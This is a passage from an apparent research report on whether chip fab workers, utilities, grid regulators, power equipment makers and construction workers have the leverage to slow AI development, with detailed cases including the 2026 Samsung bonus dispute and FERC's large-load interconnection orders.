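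The model also leaves out elections and reputation, which can give a target reasons to refuse as well as reasons to concede. In Northern Ireland in 1968, television footage of police beating civil rights marchers increased British pressure for reform, but the unionist government also depended on loyalist voters who opposed it. The government offered a limited package that did not include universal suffrage in local elections, much as Luders would predict. The home affairs minister, William Craig, fits his theory less well. Craig kept resisting even though he lost his post for it, and Turner and De Fazio conclude that ideology and emotion have to count as part of what a target stands to lose. The head of an AI company who believed deeply in the technology might likewise refuse a demand even if accepting it would be cheaper.

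### Displacement

Even a refusal that hurts its target may do little to slow AI development, because the work can move to another company or country. For example, in 2020 the outsourcing company Cognizant stopped moderating content for Meta, at substantial cost to itself, partly because of bad publicity about working conditions. Meta's work went to comparable subcontractors, according to *Labor Power and the Role of Subcontracting in the AI Economy* (Ahmad, 2026). In Hyderabad, Cognizant transferred most of its workforce to another large firm.

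Displacement of business to rivals can strengthen or weaken a refusal, depending on the demand. If a strike costs a lab $80 million of business and rivals pick up $60 million of it, the industry loses only $20 million, but the lab loses the full $80 million and may lose more if the customers never return. Competition can therefore help workers who want a raise, because their employer has more to fear from a stoppage. It hurts people who want AI development to slow down, and if the rival that gains is less careful about safety, their refusal could make matters worse by their own standards.

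The main reply is that frontier AI depends on too few suppliers for the work to move elsewhere quickly. This is persuasive for suppliers that the labs share, especially TSMC. Its competitors are too small to take over its orders, and a new fab takes years to build. TSMC's advanced lines are also already full, so it would struggle to make up the output lost during a refusal.

The reply is much weaker when the refusal is at a single lab. Customers can switch to competing models, and a rival with enough money could probably rent the extra computing power to serve them. Even where supply is concentrated, a refusal can shift AI development from one country to another. A long stoppage at TSMC would hurt a Chinese developer that gets its chips from SMIC less than it would hurt developers that rely on TSMC, and could help the Chinese developer catch up even while total chip production fell.

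Some evidence from longer periods supports Piven's reply that a company that moves becomes dependent on new workers. Silver found in *Forces of Labor* that the main sites of labor unrest shifted from country to country as industries relocated. *The Power Resources Approach* (Schmalz, Ludwig and Webster, 2018) similarly points to new groups of workers with strong workplace bargaining power in China, Mexico and Eastern Europe. But this evidence is a poor reason to expect AI development to slow, because workers who strike for higher pay may not object to what they are making.

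## Chip factory workers

Chip factory workers are in much the same position as the dockworkers and car workers whom labor scholars usually study. They work together at a few large sites, and their employers have few competitors. In May 2026, about 48,000 Samsung workers came within a day of starting an 18-day strike. Samsung settled, and many of the workers can now expect bonuses worth several hundred thousand dollars each.

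### Why stopping a fab is costly

A chip begins on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon that holds many copies of the same design. Machines build up the circuits in hundreds of steps, which take about three months for an advanced chip. Fabs run day and night, partly because the machines are too expensive to leave idle and partly because wafers spoil. Some steps must follow the last within hours, before the exposed surface oxidizes or collects contamination. A wafer can be worth $20,000, according to Fortune (2026), and a large fab has many thousands in process at once.

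Restarting is expensive too, because technicians have to clean, recalibrate and test machines that have stopped. Samsung's largest union estimated that the 18-day strike could cost the company up to 30 trillion won, or about $20 billion. According to GMT8 Press, 18 trillion won of that was lost operating profit and 12 trillion was the cost of restoring normal production. The simple model of leverage includes only losses incurred before the workers return, so it may understate how much leverage fab workers have.

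But fabs can also run for a while with fewer people than most factories. Overhead vehicles carry wafers between machines, software schedules the work, and technicians can monitor much of it from outside the clean room. Managers and engineers who are not on strike can do some of the strikers' work. Samsung workers held a one-day walkout in April 2026, and Fortune reports that output in the affected shift fell by 58 percent in the business that makes chips for other companies but by only 18 percent in memory. Memory fabs make large volumes of a few products, which probably makes them easier to run with a small crew. Memory is also what AI companies mostly buy from Samsung, so the strikers have less leverage over them. The drop would probably be larger in a long strike, as maintenance fell behind and the managers became exhausted.

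Stocks of finished chips are another buffer, but were a weak one in 2026. According to Fortune, Samsung had already sold its whole year's production of HBM4, the newest kind of high-bandwidth memory. Safety rules protect the company more reliably, because fabs use toxic gases and chemicals and some staff must stay at work during any strike. TrendForce, a market research firm, reports that this may make it harder to cause a major disruption than in other industries.

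### Samsung's 2024 strike

Samsung's first long strike did little damage. The National Samsung Electronics Union, which then had roughly 30,000 members, began a three-day strike on July 8, 2024, and soon extended it indefinitely. The union said about 6,500 people took part. Samsung said production continued without disruption, and the strikers went back to work in early August without an agreement.

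Samsung had an interest in playing down the damage, but the strikers' return without a deal suggests the company was not under much pressure. Only about a fifth of the union's members had walked out. The 2024 strike also threatened less of the AI chip supply than the same strike would have two years later, because Samsung's high-bandwidth memory struggled to pass Nvidia's tests for much of 2025.

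### The planned strike of 2026

By the spring of 2026, Samsung's profits had soared, but SK hynix had paid its workers bonuses more than three times as large as Samsung's the year before, according to union figures in Sobhan (2026), *Samsung avoids strike as workers approve massive bonus deal*. A newer union, the Samsung Electronics branch of the Samsung Group Supra-Enterprise Labor Union, had signed up more than half of the company's staff. It wanted Samsung to put 15 percent of operating profit into bonuses every year. Samsung offered a one-time payment but refused to change the bonus formula permanently, according to Tom's Hardware. About 40,000 union members rallied near Samsung's chip complex in Pyeongtaek on April 23, and the union planned to strike for 18 days from May 21.

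Estimates of what the strike would cost differed enormously.

| Who made the estimate | Estimated loss | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan, an investment bank | Over 4 trillion won | Samsung's lost sales |
| Song Heon-jae, University of Seoul | About 1 trillion won a day | Losses from factory shutdowns |
| The union | Up to 30 trillion won | Lost profit and the cost of restarting |
| Prime Minister Kim Min-seok | Up to 100 trillion won | Wider economic damage if materials had to be thrown away |

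The two highest figures deserve some skepticism, because the union wanted to look strong and the government may have wanted to justify stepping in. The lowest estimates can also be wrong. Industry observers cited by TrendForce thought that a 5 percent slowdown in memory production would cost less than 1 trillion won of revenue in a quarter, but they assumed quarterly sales of around 23 trillion won. Samsung's chip division later reported an operating profit of 142.9 trillion won for the first half of 2026, so its quarterly sales must have averaged several times what they assumed.

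On May 13, the National Labor Relations Commission, a government body, ended two days of failed mediation because the sides were too far apart and the union had asked to stop. The government then began to discuss emergency arbitration, which the labor minister can order when a dispute is likely to harm the economy or daily life. The order would have immediately banned the strike for 30 days. According to Bloomingbit's *Samsung Chip Strike Looms After Talks Fail*, no government had used this power since an airline strike in 2005.

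Samsung had meanwhile asked a court in Suwon to restrict the strike, and on May 18 the court granted most of its requests. According to Korea Economic Daily's *Court Grants Samsung Electronics Injunction Restricting Key Strike Actions*, the unions had to keep safety systems, such as ventilation and drainage, running with their usual staff and continue the work that keeps wafers and equipment from deteriorating. The order also barred the largest union from occupying Samsung's facilities. Each union would have to pay 100 million won, roughly $70,000, for every day it disobeyed.

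The judges did not say how many workers made up the "usual" staff, though Samsung had asked for at least 7,000. The order mentioned the usual level on "weekdays or weekends and holidays", which the union's lawyers argued allowed smaller weekend crews. Several lawyers interviewed for Financial News' *Although Samsung Electronics Won the Ruling, the Fire Still Smolders* (2026) doubted this. A former judge among them warned that the union would be held responsible if it supplied 6,900 workers and an accident happened.

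The type of work these employees did may have mattered more than how many of them there were. Even 7,000 people would have been less than a tenth of the chip division's roughly 78,000 staff, so most of the division could still have gone on strike. But if those 7,000 had kept the wafers and machines in good condition, they would probably have prevented much of the 12 trillion won in restart costs that the union was counting on. Yang Tae-jeong, another lawyer quoted by Financial News, thought the order effectively banned the strike, given the nature of chipmaking.

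### The deal and the vote

The two sides settled on May 20, the day before the strike was due to start. The labor minister had joined the negotiations, which JURIST's *Samsung Electronics reaches last-minute wage deal with labor union* (2026) calls highly unusual. Shim and Yang's *Samsung shares soar as strike averted* (2026) reports that Samsung agreed to set aside about 10.5 percent of operating profit for special bonuses in the chip division. It will pay them in shares for at least 10 years if the division earns more than 200 trillion won a year until 2028 and 100 trillion a year from 2029 to 2035. Pay also rose by an average of 6.2 percent.

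The bonuses vary greatly by division. According to Financial News' *Path opened for bonuses of up to 600 million won* (2026), a memory worker with a salary of 100 million won could receive up to 600 million won (about $400,000) for the year, including an existing bonus. Workers in the chip division's other businesses might get only about 200 million won. Those who make phones, televisions and appliances would get their existing bonus and shares worth 6 million won.

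Union members approved the deal on May 27 with 73.7 percent in favor, or 46,142 of 62,616 votes. Some accounts put support at 80 percent, including the one Choi Seung-ho, leader of the largest union, gave to parliament in October. That figure is the result in his own union, where 80.6 percent voted yes, compared with 21.1 percent in the National Samsung Electronics Union. The 73.7 percent figure probably overstates support across the company. A third union, Donghaeng, which mainly represents consumer electronics workers and opposed the deal, could not vote, according to Korea Economic Daily's *Samsung Electronics Labor Deal Approved With 73.7% Support, 95.5% Turnout*.

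### What the threat was worth

By JPMorgan's estimates, a strike would have cost Samsung less than meeting the union's core demands. Tom's Hardware reports that the bank expected the demands to add 21–39 trillion won to labor costs, and a strike to cause about 4 trillion won in lost sales. Under the final deal, 10.5 percent of the chip division's profit for 2026 will come to about 30 trillion won if the division earns as much in the second half of the year as it did in the first. That is as much as the union's highest estimate of the damage from a strike, and the agreement runs for 10 years.

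Samsung may have agreed anyway for several reasons. JPMorgan's figure for lost sales may leave out the costs that worried Samsung most, such as ruined wafers, a slow restart and the loss of customers to competitors, which the chairman of Samsung's board had said worried him. Paying in shares also uses less cash, and better bonuses might stop engineers from leaving for SK hynix. Government pressure probably influenced both sides, since ministers wanted to prevent a strike at a company that accounts for about a quarter of South Korea's exports.

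Choi later told parliament that the union had not negotiated on the premise of a strike, according to 권 (2026), in *최승호 삼성 노조위원장 "파업 전제로 교섭 진행했던 건 아냐"*. But in April he had told the rally that an 18-day strike would cost Samsung 18 trillion won in operating profit, and the company dropped its opposition to a permanent formula only on the last day. The threat probably helped. It is less clear that the workers could have carried it out, because nobody found out how much output would have fallen with the court's order in force, or how long the government would have let the strike continue.

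### How the bonuses split the workforce

The union began to lose members as soon as it won. Membership peaked at more than 76,000 during the negotiations but fell to 58,270 by June 4, as 김 (2026) reports in *삼성전자 초기업노조 결국 '과반' 지위 잃어…2·3 노조는 세불리기*. The union needed 64,440 members to represent half of Samsung's employees, so it lost its status as the majority union.

Consumer electronics workers felt that the union had bargained away their interests. They also thought the company was penalizing them for something they couldn't control, because expensive memory raises the chip division's profits and the consumer division's costs. *Samsung's semiconductor-consumer divide deepens from pay dispute to labor talks* (Lee, 2026) reports that the union that mostly represents them demanded the equivalent of 1,000 Samsung shares for each worker, which would cost an estimated 12 trillion won or more. Their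 division had earned 2.1 trillion won in the first half of the year. Samsung rejected the demand, saying that pay should follow each division's results. These workers have much less leverage than the memory workers at the same company, because a strike at an appliance factory would not stop Samsung's most profitable business.

The largest union responded in September by restricting membership to chip workers, and it has refused to bargain jointly with the other unions for 2027. By December it had 53,595 members, Donghaeng had 31,235, and Samsung had seven unions in all, according to *삼성전자 양대 노조, 0시 나란히 교섭 요구…2027년 임단협 시동* (박, 2026). 박 still expects the largest union to win the right to represent everyone in the next talks, because that right depends on its share of union members rather than of all employees. A smaller union of chip workers could be just as able to stop a fab, but it has fewer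 allies if the government intervenes, and the other unions have little reason to respect its strike.

The government has also made the same demand harder to repeat. On September 3 the labor ministry published guidance on which disputes can lead to a legal strike, which 박 (2026) describes in *'N% 성과급'에 선 그은 정부…노동계·경제계 모두 반발*. Workers may strike for a bonus set as a fixed sum or a percentage of salary if it counts as part of their pay, but not for a share of company profits. The ministry reasons that profits also pay for investment and affect shareholders. An employer can still agree to share profits voluntarily.

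The ministry's guidance also says that workers cannot strike over a decision to build a factory or introduce AI alone, but can strike over changes to their working conditions that are likely to follow, such as transfers. The Federation of Korean Trade Unions called the rule on bonuses arbitrary and said that guidance could not limit constitutional rights. Business groups complained that the ministry should have ruled out strikes over transfers too. If the guidance stands, chip workers who wanted to strike over how AI companies use their products would have an even weaker legal case than workers who object to AI in their own workplace.

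### SK hynix

SK hynix workers won similar bonuses without setting a date for a strike. In 2025 the company agreed to put 10 percent of its operating profit into bonuses for 10 years. It expected a profit of about 250 trillion won in 2026, which would give each of its roughly 35,000 employees around 700 million won, according to *SK hynix labor, management reach tentative agreement for 2026 wages* (Nam, 2026).

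The 2026 dispute was about how the bonus would be paid. Management wanted to pay up to 70 percent of it in shares, although it had promised cash a year earlier. The unions objected that workers' pay would then depend on the share price, which fell by almost half between June 22 and August 19 as investors feared that the boom in AI infrastructure might be near its peak. On August 13 the unions threatened collective action, and a week later their leaders accepted a deal that paid 60 percent of the bonus in shares.

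Production workers rejected that deal by 7,535 votes to 7,510. The company then offered half the bonus in cash and half in shares, and promised to cover any loss in the shares' value before employees could first sell them. It also held about 60 meetings to explain the plan. On September 16 the workers approved the new version with 57.08 percent in favor (권, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "60여 차례 설명회 끝 타결…함께 머리 맞대고 헤쳐 나갈 것"*). As at Samsung, this success led some employees to form a rival union. They wanted the whole bonus in cash, and their union, the fourth, had more than 3,300 members within a week.

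The comparison makes it harder to attribute Samsung's deal entirely to the strike threat. SK hynix was also making enormous profits and competing for the same engineers, and its workers got about as much with a vaguer threat. But collective power still made a difference at SK hynix. A majority of only 25 votes was enough to make the company improve its offer, presumably because management knew the unions could strike if talks failed.

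### Pay and the pace of AI development

Workers at Samsung and SK hynix wanted a larger and more secure share of the money that AI companies were spending on memory. None of their main demands concerned how AI is built or used.

A strike over pay could still slow AI development while it lasted, but probably not by much. If Samsung, with its one-third share of high-bandwidth memory revenue, had stopped all production for 18 days, the world would have lost about 1.6 percent of a year's supply, measured by revenue. If it had then taken three months to restart, the loss would have been about 10 percent. That would be a serious shortage, though the labs could keep using the chips they already had.

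The settlements may also make chip workers less willing to slow AI development on purpose. Samsung's special bonuses depend on very high profits in the chip division, and the company pays them in its own shares. A worker who helped reduce demand for AI chips would therefore be cutting their own pay, possibly by more than a year's salary. Some workers may have concerns about AI that matter more than the money, but no union at either company has made those concerns a reason to strike.

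The unions could in theory use their organization to demand an end to sales to AI companies. They have brought tens of thousands of people to a rally and come close to a strike. But this demand would require a strike much longer than the 18-day stoppage the government was ready to ban, and workers would probably have no legal right to hold it.

### TSMC and ASML

A long strike at TSMC would do more damage to AI development than one at Samsung, but is much less likely. TSMC's employees in Taiwan have no record of strikes like those at Samsung, and the company has never had to bargain with a powerful union there. Its founder, Morris Chang, openly opposed unions. About a third of Taiwanese workers belong to a union, but many joined occupational unions mainly to get labor insurance, and few have a union that bargains with their employer.

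TSMC also gives its workers less reason to organize because it already shares profits with them. Its board approved about NT$140 billion in bonuses and profit sharing for 2024. The Korean settlements might raise expectations in Taiwan, since engineers there can compare their bonuses with those at SK hynix. Taiwanese workers can strike effectively when they organize. Flight attendants at EVA Air stopped work for more than two weeks in 2019, but they had a union that recruited across their occupation. TSMC engineers would first have to build their own organization, and until they do, their endurance in the model is close to zero. They can still quit, and experienced engineers are hard to replace, but resignations spread over months would give TSMC time to hire.

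Workers are better organized at ASML, the Dutch company that supplies machines to TSMC. Dutch unions negotiate pay for the metal and electronics industry, and ASML's Dutch employees have a works council, an elected body that the company must consult before major reorganizations. Both have had to deal with plans ASML announced in January 2026 to cut about 1,700 jobs, mostly in the Netherlands and many of them in management, despite strong demand for its machines.

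If a strike at ASML's factory delayed new machines by a few weeks, it would affect chip production only much later, because fabs would go on using the machines they have. The engineers who maintain ASML's machines inside its customers' fabs could have a faster effect, because the most advanced machines need frequent servicing and few people outside the company know how to do it. But these engineers work in several countries under different labor laws, and a strike by those in the Netherlands would leave the machines in Taiwan running.

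## Electric utilities, grid regulators and power equipment makers

A data center can't run AI chips without electricity, and connecting it to the grid often takes longer than building it. The investment newsletter writer Gayed (2026) reports in *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill* that construction takes 12 to 18 months, while grid approval and wiring have been taking years. Utilities and their regulators could therefore delay a lot of AI development, but they seldom want to, and the law limits their power to do so.

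### From request to connection

A data center is usually a large load, a customer whose electricity demand is big enough to need special terms. Its developer asks the local utility for service at a site. The utility then studies whether its lines can carry the extra power, often with the regional grid operator, which runs the high-voltage network and electricity market across many utilities' territories. If the lines can't carry it, the study lists the upgrades needed, such as a new substation. The developer signs a contract that settles who pays, and the utility builds the upgrades and connects the site.

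| Step | Who decides | How they can delay it or set conditions | Can they refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Utility | Fees and deadlines | If the request is late or incomplete |
| Grid study | Utility and grid operator | Long queues, demands for more data | Rarely; the usual result is a list of upgrades |
| Contract | Utility, on terms the state regulator approves | Minimum payments, exit fees, deposits | If the developer rejects the terms |
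| Upgrades | Utility, equipment makers, officials who approve new lines | Waits for transformers and permits | Officials can reject a line |
| Connection | Utility and grid operator | Remote shutoff equipment, limits on use in shortages | Until the site meets technical requirements |

The conditions can be expensive. Developers have had to provide financial security equal to the expected cost of their energy over a first term that often lasts 10 years, according to Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026). But waiting usually costs a developer more. At an assumed price of $60 per megawatt-hour, electricity for a 100-megawatt data center running all year would cost about $53 million. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the data center would lose $550 million from a year's delay, about ten times as much. Most developers would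 presumably accept tough terms to connect sooner.

### The duty to serve

In the model of leverage, a utility looks very strong, but a regulated utility generally can't turn away a customer because it dislikes the customer's business. A new site often has no other supplier, and the utility can hold out far longer than strikers can because its existing customers keep paying their bills. However, a regulated utility usually has a monopoly in its territory and in return must serve anyone there who accepts the approved terms. It can tell a developer that power isn't available yet, or that the developer must pay for a substation. If it refused to serve an AI company out of concern about AI safety, it would probably lose before its state regulator.

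A grid operator's authority to refuse service is less settled. The independent monitor of PJM, the largest US grid operator, asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to declare that PJM could deny service to large loads it could not supply reliably. FERC rejected the complaint in March 2026 because the monitor had not shown that PJM would break any rule without that authority, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Denies Monitor Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads* (2026). FERC did not decide that PJM must connect everyone, and it called the underlying problem very important.

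Consumer advocates in five states supported the monitor, arguing that PJM "can and must say 'no'" until it has enough power. But PJM opposed the complaint, as did several utilities and power plant owners. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, shared the monitor's worries about prices and reliability but did not want PJM to ration connections. Even the monitor wanted data centers only to wait until there was enough capacity, a much smaller demand than stopping them.

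### Minimum payments in Ohio

Power Magazine reports that AEP Ohio, a subsidiary of the utility American Electric Power, stopped making new agreements with data centers in central Ohio in March 2023. The pause lasted more than two years. Data center demand there rose from 100 megawatts in 2020 to about 600 in 2024, by which time AEP Ohio had inquiries from over 50 customers for more than 30,000 megawatts. In recent years, the combined demand of all its customers has peaked at 8,000 to 10,500 megawatts.

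The moratorium ended after the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) approved a special rate for data centers in July 2025. New data centers of 25 megawatts or more must now pay for at least 85 percent of the electricity they reserve, whether or not they use it (WYSU, 2025). They must also sign long contracts and pay an exit fee if they leave early. Developers already in the queue had 45 days to request a formal study and pay a fee of roughly $10,000 to $100,000, according to the law firm Vorys. Those who missed a deadline went to the back of the queue.

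Developers' inquiries to AEP Ohio totaled 30,000 megawatts, but they paid for studies of only about 13,000 and signed contracts for 5,642, according to The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026). AEP Ohio says the tariff filtered out speculative projects. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association, which challenged the tariff in the state supreme court, replies that the 30,000 figure was only ever a claim to the media.

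AEP Ohio's data center rate probably stopped few data centers that developers were about to build. Developers often ask several utilities about the same project, so much of the missing demand may have gone elsewhere or never existed. AEP Ohio had signed contracts for 12,219 megawatts before the rate took effect. Its contracts now total almost 18,000 megawatts, due by 2035, which is well above the most its customers have ever used at once. During the moratorium, the company arranged on-site fuel cells for two data center operators, Amazon and Cologix, that could not get enough power from the grid.

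The data center industry argued that the rate unlawfully singled it out. PUCO answered that there were "actual, material differences" in the service data centers need, according to News From The States. This reasoning lets a regulator charge data centers more because of their effect on the grid, but offers little support for charging them more or refusing them service because of what their computers do.

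### Emergency shutoffs in Texas

Texas has concentrated on what happens after a data center connects. Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, covers new loads of 75 megawatts or more. Those that connect after 2025 must have equipment that lets the grid operator, ERCOT, or the utility cut their supply in an emergency that would otherwise force it to black out other customers. ERCOT can also tell large sites with backup generators to switch to them when a shortage is close. Developers must pay at least $100,000 for the initial study and disclose whether they are seeking power for a similar project elsewhere in the state.

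Cutting a customer's supply in this way is called curtailment. It can halt a working data center within minutes, but it would rarely last long. Forty hours of curtailment a year would take away less than half a percent of a site's running time, and backup generators could cover some of that. ERCOT also can't use these powers to press for a limit on AI, because those powers exist to keep the grid stable.

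Curtailment can even speed up AI development, because a data center that agrees to stop during peaks in demand can connect before the utility builds new lines or plants. Grids have spare capacity for most of the year and run short only at those peaks. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in 2025 that the US grid could take on about 76 gigawatts of new load if the new customers accepted curtailment for 0.25 percent of the year. The Southwest Power Pool, the grid operator for much of the central United States, began offering on July 1, 2026 to connect large loads on condition that it can curtail them, according to Climate Solutions Law (2026).

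### Dublin's limit on connections

Ireland went further than Ohio or Texas. Data centers used 5 percent of the country's metered electricity in 2015 and 22 percent in 2024, most of it around Dublin. In 2021 the national energy regulator told grid companies to consider a data center's location and whether it could generate its own power before offering it a connection. EirGrid, which runs the high-voltage network, then effectively stopped offering new connections to data centers in the Dublin area and expected not to resume until 2028.

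The limit shows that a grid company can refuse a whole class of customer for years if the regulator agrees. Data centers still used more electricity every year because those with existing contracts kept growing. Some developers sought gas connections to generate their own power, and others could build in another country. In December 2025 the regulator replaced the freeze with conditions. New data centers must provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, that can match their demand, and they must eventually get the equivalent of 80 percent of their annual use from new Irish renewable projects.

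### Where federal rules stand

The United States has no national rule on connecting large loads. In October 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, asked FERC to begin writing one. States objected that this would intrude on their authority. They regulate retail service, while FERC regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales, according to the law firm Day Pitney. On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered the six grid operators it regulates to justify their rules for large loads or propose better ones. It expected this to be faster and less open to lawsuits than writing a national rule, according to National Law Review. It left the rulemaking open for possible use in regions those operators don't cover.

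FERC's main aim is to connect data centers faster while protecting other customers from the cost. Its announcement of the large-load orders mentions "leading the global race on artificial intelligence". FERC suggested that grid operators finish their studies of large loads in 60 to 90 days, according to RMI's *Understanding FERC's Large Load Orders*. Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act (Howland 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*).

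FERC has also blocked an attempt to be tougher on data centers. PJM wanted to make new data centers of 50 megawatts or more the first to lose power in a shortage, starting in June 2027, unless they brought new generation with them. In its latest auction for future generating capacity, PJM secured 6,831 megawatts less than it needed (Gayed 2026, *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage*). In October FERC rejected most of the plan, finding that it intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

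All six operators filed new proposals in November 2026. PJM now wants to study new loads and new power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Customers that take a faster connection would have to cut their use within five minutes when PJM asks. Gayed reports that a customer's first failure to do so would lead to a 120-day suspension and a second would end the service. MISO, which covers much of the Midwest, proposed a nonrefundable application fee of $250,000.

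Large customers dislike parts of PJM's plan. John Miller of the Corporate Energy Buyers Association argues in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* (Miller, 2026) that it would slow connections. Comments on the proposals are due in mid-December, and no proposal can take effect unless FERC accepts it.

### Why utilities want data centers

Most regulated utilities earn their profits from what they build. The regulator lets them recover the cost of lines, substations and (in some states) power plants from customers, along with a return for shareholders. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on lines and substations to serve a data center, shareholders put up half, and the regulator allows a 10 percent return on that half. Shareholders earn about $50 million in the first year, and somewhat less each year as the equipment ages. A utility that refuses the data center gives up this profit.

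AEP stands to gain a great deal. In February 2026 it announced signed agreements for 56 gigawatts of new load by 2030, double the figure of four months earlier. It also announced a five-year capital plan of $72 billion, with possible further investments of $5–8 billion (AEP 2026). About 36 of the 56 gigawatts are in Texas, according to T&D World's *AEP Adds 28 GW in Four Months to Load Additions Forecast* (2026). The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025) quotes AEP telling investors that the minimum payments also raise its revenue. The association criticizes the rate, but the comment makes sense because guaranteed payments protect a utility from building for a customer who never arrives.

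Regulators have more reason to be cautious, because they answer to elected officials or directly to voters. In Georgia, where voters choose them, two commissioners lost their seats in November 2025 amid anger over electricity bills. Regulators usually respond by protecting other customers rather than by keeping data centers out. In August 2026 the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) ordered AEP Ohio to shield its other customers from data centers' effects on energy prices (PUCO 2026). When PUCO approved the utility's data center rate a year earlier, its chair said the settlement would also let data centers "continue to thrive" in Ohio (PUCO 2025). A regulator with these aims might slow AI development if bills rose sharply, but would have little reason to continue once someone found a way to cover the added costs.

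### Generating power on site

A developer that can't get a grid connection quickly can bring its own power plant, as xAI did with gas turbines at Colossus. Relying entirely on that plant avoids the utility's queue but still requires gas and usually an air permit. The developer can also combine its own plant with a smaller grid connection. In December 2025 FERC told PJM to offer new kinds of service to data centers that share a site with a power plant. A site that mostly runs on its own generators could then reserve less grid power and perhaps avoid years of upgrades, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*.

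On-site generation weakens the utility's position, but it makes the developer depend on the companies that build generators, as Piven would expect. GE Vernova is sold out through 2028, so a developer who orders a large turbine today may wait longer for it than for a grid connection. Nuclear power takes even longer. In October 2026 Google agreed to buy 890 megawatts of new output from upgrades to existing reactors, but Gayed reports that the first upgrade will arrive in about 2028 and the last at the end of 2032.

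Developers have alternatives to large turbines, including smaller turbines, gas engines, fuel cells and solar panels with batteries. More manufacturers make these, so the shortage of large turbines can delay on-site power and make it more expensive but probably can't stop it.

### Turbine and transformer makers

GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Japan's Mitsubishi Heavy Industries dominate the market for large gas turbines. The research group Global Energy Monitor found in 2025 that they were supplying about two-thirds of the gas-fired capacity under construction. Gayed puts GE Vernova's total order backlog, which also covers grid equipment, at $196.7 billion, about five times its 2025 revenue. New competitors can't enter the market quickly because turbine blades have to survive extreme heat and few suppliers can cast them.

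Power equipment makers already slow AI development without refusing customers, because they have expanded production cautiously. They are cautious partly because demand for turbines collapsed in the late 2010s and left them with too many factories. They profit from selling to data centers, so only their governments or workers are likely to interrupt production on purpose.

Transformer production is less concentrated. Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy, GE Vernova and South Korea's Hyosung and HD Hyundai Electric all make large transformers, and the United States imports about four-fifths of those it uses. The special steel in their cores is a narrower chokepoint, because Cleveland-Cliffs is the only US producer. The United Auto Workers represents workers at the company's main plant for this steel, in Butler, Pennsylvania. A strike there would hurt American transformer factories, but they could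 import steel or finished cores if tariffs and foreign supply allowed.

Union strength varies among the turbine factories. GE Vernova's main US plant for large gas turbines is in South Carolina, where only about 3 percent of workers belong to a union. Siemens Energy's German workers have a strong union, IG Metall, and representatives on the company's supervisory board. In France, GE planned in 2019 to cut 792 jobs at its gas turbine business in Belfort, and reduced the number to 485 after workers blocked the site. The workers won this concession even though demand for turbines was weak, but blocking a site goes beyond withholding labor.

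Workers' ability to disrupt turbine supply has had only a small test during the AI boom. In August 2025, about 600 workers at GE Aerospace sites in Ohio and Kentucky went on strike for roughly four weeks. Their work included marine and industrial engines of a type that GE Vernova adapts to generate electricity. The strike was too small and short to show what a long stoppage at a main turbine factory would do.

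When the manufacturer's order book is full, such a strike delays data centers more, because the factory has no spare capacity to catch up and rival makers are busy too. But the manufacturer also loses few customers, so it may be in less of a hurry to settle. Turbine workers could therefore have more power to delay AI development than to win a raise, while the opposite is true of staff at a single AI lab.

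### Utility workers

Line crews and plant operators could in theory do more immediate damage than any factory worker, because they keep existing data centers running. But utilities plan carefully for strikes. When the New York utility Con Edison locked out about 8,000 workers in July 2012, roughly 5,000 managers kept the power on for almost four weeks. The company put off major construction projects during the lockout, and the governor helped end the dispute as storms approached.

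This suggests that utility workers have more leverage over new data centers than over existing ones. Managers can keep a grid running for a month but probably can't also build substations. A long strike by line crews would delay new connections, and the public might tolerate those delays much longer than blackouts. The crews would still need a reason to strike, and data centers bring them years of well-paid work.

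## Construction workers and the communities that host data centers

A data center needs construction crews and, in most places, local government approval. US construction unions have mostly welcomed the work, while many nearby residents want the data centers built elsewhere.

### Electricians, pipefitters and the cost of delay

AI data centers need extensive wiring and cooling pipework, so developers depend heavily on electricians and pipefitters. An apprenticeship in either trade usually takes four or five years, longer than it takes to build a data center, so developers short of workers have to attract them from other jobs. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, report that companies building in Abilene, Texas, pay inflated wages and house workers on site. Some also buy prefabricated sections, which need fewer skilled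 workers to install.

A strike could cost a developer much more than a raise. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt data center loses about $1.5 million for each day of delay. If 1,000 people build it over 18 months and each costs $800 a day, a 10 percent raise would cost about $31 million, roughly as much as a three-week delay.

A three-week strike doesn't always delay a data center's opening by three weeks. A contractor interviewed by Construction Dive (2026) calls electrical equipment the biggest bottleneck, with waits that often exceed 40 to 60 weeks. If the equipment hasn't arrived, a strike by the people who would install it may delay the opening very little. Nonunion firms could also take over some of the work, since only about one in ten US construction workers belongs to a union.

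### Project labor agreements

Before construction begins, unions often give up the right to strike until the project is finished. They do this in a project labor agreement, in which the unions and the developer or its main contractor set pay, hours and hiring rules for every trade on the site. In return, contractors usually agree to hire through the unions. An arbitrator settles disputes. The unions therefore have the most leverage before they sign. Workers can still quit, but they rarely do so all at once.

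This is a good bargain for a union that mainly wants work for its members. The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) expects its largest project labor agreement ever at Intel's chip factories in Ohio, according to *Bargaining Chips*, an article in the student journal Brown Political Review. The article reports 7,000 construction jobs for at least a decade, including up to 3,000 for electricians. IBEW Local 26, in the Washington, D.C. area, pays to advertise its members to data center developers in the trade publication Data Center Frontier.

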